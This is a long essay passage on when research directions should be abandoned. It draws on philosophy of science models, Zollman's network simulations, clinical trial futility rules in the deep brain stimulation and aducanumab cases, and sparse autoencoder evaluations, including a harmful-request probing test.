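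The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion sets no time limit. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and go on to a long period of success. Feyerabend asked why scientists who may wait for a recovery shouldn't wait a little longer. A fixed deadline would solve this problem, but it would also condemn programmes that would have recovered just after it. In a later essay, Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record, but he added that journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse them money. Without funding, that permission is of little use to researchers whose work needs expensive computers.

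Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but they can reasonably work on a different one. Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* describes nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research for decades while declining to accept it. Laudan judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by its rate of progress. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticises this rule, after summarising it as saying that scientists can rationally pursue a research tradition if its ability to solve problems is growing faster than that of any rival.

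Laudan's rule protects a young direction that has solved little but is improving quickly. It gives less protection to one whose first serious tests have gone badly, because its measured progress will be slow. The rate of progress also depends on how many people are doing the work, so a direction that everyone has left will make no progress however good it is. And if all scientists follow the rule, they will still crowd into the same direction.

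Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that "theory choice" is ambiguous, and separates judgements about whether a theory is successful from judgements about whether it deserves further work. On one common definition, pursuing an idea is rational for a person or group if it serves their goals. A direction can then be worth pursuing for a field but not for a team that needs results within five years.

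Kitcher doubts that the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is enough to justify work on the weaker theory. A scientist who works alone and wants only to believe true things should pursue the better-supported theory as well as accept it, since work on a theory that is probably false is likely to produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory makes sense only when others are already working on the stronger one.

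### Twenty researchers and two methods

Kitcher's model has N researchers who want to solve the same problem and can choose between two methods. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is

P(n) = p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the chance of success approaches p as people join. Each new person adds less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added.

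Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.2, and p is 60% for the stronger method and 30% for the weaker one. A researcher working alone would have an 11% chance of success with the stronger method and a 5% chance with the weaker one, so researchers who ignore what the others are doing will all choose the stronger method.

| On stronger method | On weaker method | Chance that stronger succeeds | Chance that weaker succeeds | Total |
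|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 58.7% | 5.4% | 64.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 77.8% |

The twentieth person on the stronger method adds only about 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first person on the weaker method adds 5.4. The best number for the stronger method is

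n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (4 + 0.69) / 0.4 = 11.7

or 12 in whole people.

If discouraging results reduce the weaker method's p from 30% to 5%, the best division becomes 16 people on the stronger method and 4 on the weaker. This gives a 60.3% chance of success, compared with 58.9% if everyone leaves the weaker method. The gain is small, but the weaker method's p would have to fall to about 1.3% before it was best for nobody to work on it. In these terms, Smith and colleagues' speculation that the community had over-invested in sparse autoencoders means that the last people to join would have added more elsewhere, which can be true even if the best number of people is well above zero.

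The result depends on how returns change as more people work on a method. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If such a method needs ten people to reach its full potential, one person achieves less than 3% of that potential and two achieve about 10%. If either method would need the whole workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the stronger one.

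### Credit and the division of labour

Nobody assigns researchers to methods in this way, but Kitcher argues that ambition can lead them to a similar division. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 20 researchers use the stronger method, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize. Someone who switches to the weaker method, with its original p of 30%, has a 5.4% chance. People keep switching until 15 use the stronger method and 5 use the weaker one. Each then has a chance of about 3.8%, which switching would lower. The community's chance of success is then 76%, close to the best possible.

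The prize works less well after bad news. If the weaker method's p has fallen to 5%, a lone researcher on it has a 0.9% chance of winning the prize and would do better to join the others. In this example, prize-seekers abandon the method once its p falls below about 16%, even though the community would benefit from having someone on it until p falls below about 1.3%. When a method needs a critical mass of researchers, one person has even less reason to try it alone. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group may solve this problem.

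The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the argument by examining the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. A second team that reaches the same result adds little to what society knows, so rewarding it would encourage duplication. Under this rule, a researcher considering a long shot must also account for the chance that the most promising approach will succeed first. Fewer researchers therefore choose long shots than if every success were rewarded, and Strevens thinks the resulting division of effort is often more efficient.

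Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, replies that this defence assumes published findings are reliable, while the rule discourages scientists from repeating them. A faulty test that gave discouraging results can therefore go uncorrected if nobody gets credit for running it again. Kitcher's and Strevens's models also assume that scientists know how everyone else is working and how likely each method is to succeed. The University of Pennsylvania research page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work with Ryan Muldoon which found that slightly weakening two of the models' main assumptions leads to very different behaviour.

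### Zollman's simulations

In Kitcher's model, scientists know the chances of success. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* studies scientists who have to learn which method is better, and who learn about a new method only if someone uses it.

He begins with four medical researchers, A to D, who disagree about how likely a new treatment is to be better than the old one. Only C and D think it more likely than not, so only they try it. The new treatment really is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and the two together have a ratio of 0.44.

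| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below one half and nobody uses the new treatment again. Work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have run another experiment and might have discovered the error.

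Zollman then simulated larger groups. The main settings appear in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), in which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the work. The old method succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each run goes as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random belief between 0 and 1 that the new method is better.
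2. Scientists whose belief is above one half use the new method 1,000 times, and the others use the old one.
3. Each scientist sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.
4. The scientists choose again. The run ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Unlike a player using the Gittins index, these scientists never work on the method that looks worse in order to learn about it.

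Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds links from one member of the ring to everyone else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in the cycle found the better method most often, and groups in the complete network found it least often but much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists and found that groups with fewer links were generally more reliable. For groups of six, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

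Bad luck can easily mislead these scientists. In a batch of 1,000 attempts, the new method should succeed about 501 times, but chance typically moves the number up or down by about 16. In about 46% of batches, it succeeds fewer than 500 times and looks worse than the old method. In a complete network, everyone reacts to the same unlucky batch at once. Zollman found that about four times as many scientists changed methods after disappointing results in the complete network of six as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one scientist was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

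Stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. In a later version of the model, Zollman gave the scientists initial beliefs that took a lot of evidence to change, and the complete network then became the most reliable. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. A community benefits when disagreement lasts long enough to test both methods properly and then ends.

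### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers first proposed in 1875. The rival theory was that stomach acid causes them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach after examining tissue from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. In the usual account, researchers believed Palmer and dropped the bacterial theory for decades. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

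Researchers were mistaken to stop studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers, and the idea was later revived successfully, but Palmer's study probably did not cause them to stop. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers therefore seem to have abandoned the idea before Palmer published. The search could have missed unpublished work and work in other languages.

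Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early researchers blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors had come to believe that stress was to blame. Yet Šešelja and Christian Straßer had earlier concluded that the bacterial theory still deserved work in the 1950s, because researchers could have answered each of the main objections with methods available at the time.

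The correction leaves Zollman's mechanism without its best historical example. Radomski and colleagues think a replacement will be hard to find, because scientists usually respond to a surprising negative result by arguing about it. More people might also notice the mistakes in a widely read study. Palmer himself cited a 1940 study containing a warning that his kind of stain was unsuitable.

### How far the simulations apply

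Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helps only when the two methods are hard to tell apart. With ten scientists making 1,000 attempts per round, raising the new method's success rate from 50.1% to 51% reduced the cycle's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared. At that rate, only about 5% of batches make the new method look worse than the old one, so even a complete network rarely settles on the worse method.

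The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100% of the time, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Smaller batches of data increase the advantage, because scientists then change their minds more often on weak evidence. In a different model with eight scientists, the cycle did better when the scientists tried the apparently worse method 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they tried it 35% of the time.

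Interpretability has some of the features that make learning hard, such as a small community and noisy tests. But nobody has measured whether its methods are as hard to tell apart as those in Zollman's simulations, and less communication between researchers doesn't help when a new method loses badly to a baseline. The simulations also leave out what work on one method can reveal about another. Work on linear probes, for example, can reveal something about sparse autoencoders, and Zollman notes that researchers may return to an abandoned method if work on its rival is informative about it. Finally, the success rates in the simulations never change, whereas interpretability methods improve as people work on them.

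The simulations can show that a group of sensible people may abandon the better method without any of them reasoning badly, but not how often this happens. Laboratory experiments offer some support for the underlying idea. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews several in which groups searched for the best solution to a difficult problem, and limiting the information they shared sometimes improved their results by making them try more varied solutions. He now describes such variety as useful for hard problems and unimportant for easy ones. He also points out that exploration is a public good, because the person who tries the less promising option will probably get a worse result, while everyone learns from it. Individuals will therefore tend to explore too little unless someone pays them to explore.

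Keeping scientists apart preserves variety but has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that create this variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Sharing fewer failures would be especially odd in interpretability, where teams already repeat failures that others left unpublished. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to let scientists see all the data and to protect the weaker method in other ways. Some researchers can keep testing it after it falls behind, or the field can agree on how much evidence is enough to treat a method as refuted.

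## Neuroscience trials stopped early by a rule set in advance

Clinical researchers often agree before a trial starts what results would be bad enough to stop it. A large trial takes years and exposes patients to side effects, so its designers may plan an interim analysis, a look at the data while the trial is still running. They may also set a futility rule, which ends the trial if success has become unlikely. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good rule will probably stop the trial if the treatment doesn't work and probably won't if it does. Researchers may still stop a trial of a treatment that works or continue one of a treatment that doesn't, but statisticians can calculate how often each mistake will happen under a given rule.

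In a double-blind trial, a statistician who knows which patients are getting the real treatment makes the calculation the rule requires. An independent committee of experts reviews it and advises the sponsor, usually the company paying for the trial, which makes the decision. The doctors treating the patients do not apply the rule because interim results could reveal who is getting the real treatment, which neither they nor the patients know.

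Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, recommend asking whether a trial is likely to end without a statistically significant result, and whether a non-significant result would show that the treatment doesn't work. In one trial of drugs against blood clots in COVID-19 outpatients, the planners expected 4–8% of untreated patients to die or have a serious complication. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five had done so. The trial could no longer show whether the drugs worked, and the investigators stopped it. A failed HIV vaccine trial was more useful because, with more than 5,000 participants, it was large enough to show reliably that the vaccine did not work.

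Sometimes a trial is worth finishing even when success is unlikely. Doctors used to give heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and only strong evidence from a trial could convince them that the drugs were harmful.

### Conditional power

Many futility rules use conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed given the results so far. Success usually means that a test statistic, Z, reaches 1.96. Z is the difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated patients, divided by the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce. If the treatment has no effect, Z reaches 1.96 2.5% of the time.

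Suppose a trial is halfway through and Z is 0.5, so the treated patients are doing slightly better, but by no more than chance could easily explain. The formula is

conditional power = Φ( (Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the fraction of the data collected so far, 0.5 in this case. θ is the average value Z would have at the end of a full trial, for an assumed treatment effect. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution. Z√t is the first half's contribution to the final statistic, and θ(1 − t) is what the second half should add on average.

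The first half contributes about 0.35. If the present trend continues, the second half will add the same amount, for an expected total of 0.71, which is 1.25 short of success. The second half's contribution has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so the trial will succeed only if that contribution is at least 1.8 standard deviations above its expected value. The probability of that is 3.8%.

The designers were more hopeful. They chose a trial size that gave 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success if the treatment worked as well as they expected, which corresponds to a θ of 2.80. If they were right and the first half was unlucky, the second half is expected to add 1.40, bringing the expected total to 1.75 and giving the trial a 38.5% chance of success.

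| Assumption about the second half | Expected final Z | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment has no effect | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| The present trend continues | 0.71 | 3.8% |
| Midway between trend and design | 1.23 | 15% |
| The effect assumed at design is real | 1.75 | 38.5% |

A common rule is to stop if conditional power is below 20%. In this example, the rule would end the trial under the first three assumptions but not the fourth, even though the data are the same, so the decision depends on what the committee assumes about the results still to come.

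In the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2, a stopping rule halted enrolment even though the drug worked well enough to show a statistically significant benefit when researchers analysed the final data more than a year later. The rule calculated conditional power by assuming that the present trend would continue. Halfway through the trial, the result was 10.3%, below the 20% cutoff, and the sponsor stopped enrolling patients. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power would have been 62% under the design assumption. A later reanalysis looked at seven points in the trial and found that, on the measure the committee had used, conditional power fell below 20% only at the point when the committee looked.

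Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend using the design assumption for the main calculation. If a trial with 90% power applies a 20% cutoff repeatedly and assumes that the present trend will continue, it can miss a real effect about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. Under the design assumption, the figure stays close to 10%. But they admit that this assumption may be unrealistic once the data are in, and that using it lets more trials continue when they have little chance of success. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* adopts the design assumption because it gives trials the least chance of stopping early. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* is more favourable to the present trend, and suggests considering it after about 30% of the data have been collected if researchers want to be able to stop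 early.

Reverse conditional power avoids the choice. It is the chance that a trial ending exactly at the threshold of success would have had interim results this bad or worse. In the example it is about 10%, well above the 2.5% cutoff that Ortega-Villa and colleagues describe, so the trial would continue. Interpretability teams lack a similar number for how often a good direction has early results as poor as theirs.

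Researchers who stop a trial early rarely report enough for others to check the decision. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that researchers claimed futility without giving any statistical details in about two-thirds of the trials examined. They gave a value for conditional power in only 11 trials, and stated what they had assumed about the remaining data in only two of those.

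### Deep brain stimulation for depression

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain. In 2005 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported trying it on six people whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. They targeted the subcallosal cingulate, a region more active during sadness. Four of the six had a lasting benefit. The researchers then treated 14 more patients. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* gives an overall response rate of 55% at the last follow-up, up to six years later.

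These studies had no control group, so the device company St. Jude Medical sponsored one that did, called BROADEN. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues, 2017) describes the plan to enrol 201 patients at up to 20 hospitals. Every patient would have the surgery. Two weeks later, staff would switch on the stimulation for two-thirds of them and only pretend to do so for the rest. For six months, neither the patients nor the doctors rating their depression would know who was in which group. A patient would count as responding if their depression score, averaged over months four to six, fell by at least 40% and their general functioning did not get worse. The designers expected 40% of treated patients and 18.5% of the others to respond.

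The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a futility analysis once at least 75 patients had reached the six-month point. The analysts assumed that the effect in the remaining patients would be midway between the effect the designers had hoped for and the effect observed so far, and they simulated the rest of the trial 5,000 times. The rule was to stop if fewer than 10% of the simulations succeeded. The plan also allowed the sponsor to stop for its own reasons.

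At that point, 20% of treated patients and 17% of the control group had responded, and the estimated chance of success was 17%. St. Jude ended enrolment although the trial had not met its futility rule, as the blogger Neurocritic (2017) pointed out by quoting the published paper. Neurocritic had earlier mistakenly reported that the FDA halted the trial, and the trade publication Citeline had to correct the same error in *Abbott’s Plan For DBS Depression Therapy Wins FDA’s Breakthrough Designation*.

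The 17% chance depended heavily on how the two assumptions were combined. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 2% if the trend up to that point had continued, and nearly 50% if the remaining patients had responded as the designers hoped.

St. Jude's decision was still defensible. Completing the trial would have meant brain surgery for more than 100 further patients. In the 90 patients who took part, the difference in response rates was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +20. The designers had hoped for a difference of 21.5 points, which now looked unlikely. But the shortened trial could not rule out a benefit of 10 points, which would have mattered to people who had tried everything else.

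### The later open-label results

After six months, staff switched on the stimulation for everyone. Many patients stayed in the study for up to two years, and more of them improved. *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* (Khairuddin, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 38 of 77 patients responded within two years and that 20 went into remission. *Long-Term Outcomes of Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Crowell, Riva-Posse and colleagues, 2019) covers another 28 patients with electrodes in the same region.

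Both sets of results are open-label, meaning that everyone knew they were getting the treatment. This evidence is weaker because there is no comparison group, and some people with long-standing depression improve over two years anyway, while others improve because they expect to or because they see attentive doctors every month. BROADEN also let patients change their medication and psychotherapy after the blinded phase. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* notes that nobody outside the original research group had replicated its newer results, and that part of the benefit might come from how intensively the group cared for its patients.

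Holtzheimer and colleagues offered several reasons why the blinded phase might have missed a real effect. BROADEN's patients had been in their current depressive episode for about 12 years on average, compared with about five in earlier studies. Strict rules limited how far doctors could adjust the stimulation, and patients improved more once the rules were relaxed. Newer brain scans might also help surgeons target the right nerve fibres. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The control patients also did not improve significantly during their own first six months of stimulation.

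A second randomised trial, which tested stimulation of a different region, makes the optimistic reading harder to accept. As with the first trial, earlier open-label work had found high response rates, with 53% of patients responding to stimulation of this region after a year. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that the second trial also failed its main test.

Abbott, which bought St. Jude, kept developing the treatment, and the FDA designated it a potential breakthrough. In China, Linbin Wang and colleagues tested stimulation of two other brain regions in 26 patients. According to HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation yields improvements in refractory depression* (2025), half responded and 35% went into remission, but this was again in an open-label phase. Twenty years after the first patients were treated, researchers still do not have a large blinded trial that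 shows a benefit.

Some of the researchers involved think a public failure can itself lead people to abandon work they should continue. Joseph Fins, Mayberg and colleagues, whom Neurocritic quotes, wrote that work can become "toxic" after a negative report, leaving few people with a reason to study which patients did respond. Neurocritic was happy for investigators to look for better targets and settings, but objected to the suggestion that calling the trial a failure was irresponsible.

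### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which together included 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks for 18 months. The main outcome was the change in dementia severity, scored on a scale from 0 to 18.

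The plan called for a futility analysis once about half of the patients had had time to finish. Biogen would consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. An outside company made the calculation, and an independent committee reviewed it. The analysts used pooled data from both trials to predict the results of the remaining patients in each. The designers had judged that pooling would work better than using each trial's own data if the drug's effects differed no more than moderately between the trials.

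The analysis met the criterion, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019. In October, Biogen (2019) announced that the prediction had been wrong. The futility analysis had used data from the 1,748 patients enrolled early enough to complete the 18 months. By the time the trials ended, that number had risen to 2,066, and in this larger dataset EMERGE had succeeded but ENGAGE had not.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
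|---|---|---|
| Decline at the futility analysis | 18% slower | 15% faster |
| Conditional power with pooled data | Below 20% | Below 20% |
| Conditional power with each trial's own data | 59% | 0% |
| Decline in the final data | 22% slower (p = 0.012) | 2% faster (p = 0.83) |

The analysts pooled data from the two trials, so a benefit in one and an apparent harm in the other roughly cancelled out, and they predicted that both would fail. Separate predictions would have given EMERGE a 59% chance of success, and the trials would have continued.

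Biogen had also raised the dose for some patients while the trials were running. Aducanumab can cause brain swelling, especially in people with a gene variant called ApoE ε4, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. At first, the high dose for these carriers was 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In March 2017 Biogen raised it to 10, the same as for everyone else in the high-dose group. ENGAGE had by then enrolled about 200 more people than EMERGE, so fewer of its patients benefited from the change. The futility analysis relied on the earliest patients in both trials, many of whom had spent much of their treatment on the lower dose.

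The dispute then moved to the FDA, where ten of the 11 members of an advisory committee voted against aducanumab in November 2020 and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used a faster procedure, under which it accepted the removal of amyloid as a sign of likely benefit and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that patients did better, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. Three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history", as Walsh, Merrick and colleagues (2021) report in *Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s disease?* The European regulator refused approval in December 2021.

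In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial (Biogen, 2024). The trial would have taken more time and money, better drugs were likely to arrive before it finished, and no partner had offered to pay for it. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy. It moved much of the money to its other Alzheimer's work, including lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid.

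### Was the stop wrong, or the revival?

The argument against stopping the trials does not depend on aducanumab being a good drug. The calculation assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials and that its effect would not change much over time. The interim data contradicted the first assumption, and the change of dose had made the second doubtful two years earlier. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of whom worked for Biogen, concede that someone should have checked both assumptions at the time. Because the trials stopped early, more than a third of the patients never had the chance to complete 18 months of treatment, and their results might have settled the disagreement between the trials.

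Later evidence gives some support to EMERGE's result. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. The difference in EMERGE was 0.39 points on the same scale. *Aducanumab produced a clinically meaningful benefit in association with amyloid lowering* (Cummings, Aisen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a benefit of this kind matters to patients. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* says that the FDA's statisticians drew several incorrect conclusions against the drug, but also that the FDA's clinical reviewers were too quick to dismiss ENGAGE.

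One argument against the revival is that EMERGE and ENGAGE had the same design but conflicting results, and Biogen asked regulators to rely on EMERGE, the favourable one. Biogen attributed the ENGAGE result to too few patients having received the full dose for long enough, but it offered this explanation after researchers had seen the data. ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 full doses did seem to do better, but people who can tolerate that many doses may differ from those who cannot, so the comparison is not randomised. The benefit in EMERGE was also small, and more than a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on their scans, usually without symptoms.

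The value of the whole drug class is still in dispute. In April 2026, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. They judged the effect on memory and dementia severity after 18 months to be trivial (*Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*). Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports an objection similar to the one raised against Biogen's futility analysis: only two of the 17 trials tested drugs that doctors still use, and averaging them with failed drugs was bound to make them look weak. But Robert Howard, one of the researchers quoted in the article, points out that the benefits in individual trials were small too.

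Biogen should probably have let the trials finish, and the FDA could still have been wrong to approve the drug on the incomplete data. The conclusion about Biogen is more secure because it depends only on a calculation that anyone can check.

Reversals like this also attract far more attention than ordinary stops. An earlier trial of gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, had a 6% chance of success at its interim analysis, below the cutoff of 15%. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* reports that the committee recommended stopping and the sponsor agreed. The survey found that conditional power was typically low among stopped trials with enough data to calculate it, so most of these decisions were probably not close.

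### What carries over to interpretability

An interpretability team can use the same formula for a single experiment if it fixes the test in advance. Suppose it plans to compare its method with a linear probe on 40 similar but independent datasets, and looks at the results after 20. If Z is 0.5, the method's chance of showing an improvement is again 4% or 39%, depending on what the team assumes about the other 20. Like a trial committee, the team should write down that assumption before it looks.

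Pooling results is as risky in interpretability as it was for aducanumab. A method that is good at finding errors in datasets but bad at detecting harmful requests may have an average score close to the baseline's, and a team that looks only at the average could abandon it even though it is useful for the first task. The team should also keep results from before and after a major repair separate, but it should say in advance which results would count against the new version. Otherwise, it will be open to the objection that critics raised to Biogen's explanation of ENGAGE.

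Clinical trials also separate the people who developed a treatment from those who judge its interim results. Interpretability researchers usually judge their own early results. Another team could run the agreed test with little extra work, although BROADEN shows that a funder may still stop the research for other reasons.

The largest difference is that doctors and regulators usually agree on an endpoint before a trial starts, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as a good result. A substitute endpoint can mislead. Aducanumab removed amyloid in both trials, but patients did measurably better in only one. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations more accurately without becoming more useful.

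A trial also has a planned size, so statisticians know when it is halfway through. The t in the formula has no clear meaning for a research direction, which has no fixed end, and this is one reason some interpretability teams use time limits instead. Finally, a futility rule can end a trial without ending the direction. Research on deep brain stimulation continued after BROADEN, and companies kept developing antibodies against amyloid after a series of failed trials. Before starting another trial, a funder also has to weigh the payoff and the alternatives, which conditional power leaves out.

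## Sparse autoencoders: discouraging tests and the decisions that followed

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began without an agreed endpoint, and more than a year passed before anyone compared SAEs with simpler methods across a wide range of practical tasks.

The main wave of work followed Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* in October 2023. Google DeepMind took up SAEs because they might turn any activation into readable features, which would have made many other interpretability problems far easier. Marks later said that many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on large commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the method still worked at that scale.

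### What researchers measured at first

An SAE's training balances accuracy against simplicity. In the standard version, it minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An SAE that uses more features at once can reconstruct the activations more accurately, but people find the result harder to interpret. Researchers published at least eight SAE designs between October 2023 and December 2024 and judged them mainly by this trade-off.

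Some researchers already doubted these scores. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a language model's activations at a single layer were replaced with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

The usual way of reporting results hid this loss. Suppose a model has a prediction error of 2.0, which rises to 2.5 with the SAE inserted and to 10 if the layer's activations are all set to zero. The SAE has "recovered" 7.5 of the 8 points, or 94%, even though an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is a large loss of performance for a good model, because the last improvements are the hardest to get. Leo Gao agreed that such percentages were misleadingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAE quality, though he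 guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues on Nanda's team then looked for a practical task on which to compare SAEs with a simpler method. They wanted one that had an objective score, mattered to other people, and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, and published the results in March 2025.

The team's baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use every number in the model's activations and can therefore pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features has less freedom to do this. The team predicted that SAE probes might do better on new kinds of request, though it did not expect them to beat the baseline on familiar kinds.

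The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They labeled each request by what the user wanted, so a disguised harmful request still counted as harmful even if it fooled the model.

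This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. Its jailbreaks and innocent twists were also new, and the team had kept the weaker jailbreaks for training to make the final test harder.

The team measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of request.

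The best single SAE feature did worse, although it sometimes came close after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Probes that combined up to 50 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests with about five or more. But they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the new kinds of request, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Part of the reason was that the SAEs discarded useful information. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on the new kinds. After the SAE was trained further, the drop on the new kinds was 0.039. A team that tested only on familiar requests would hardly have noticed the loss.

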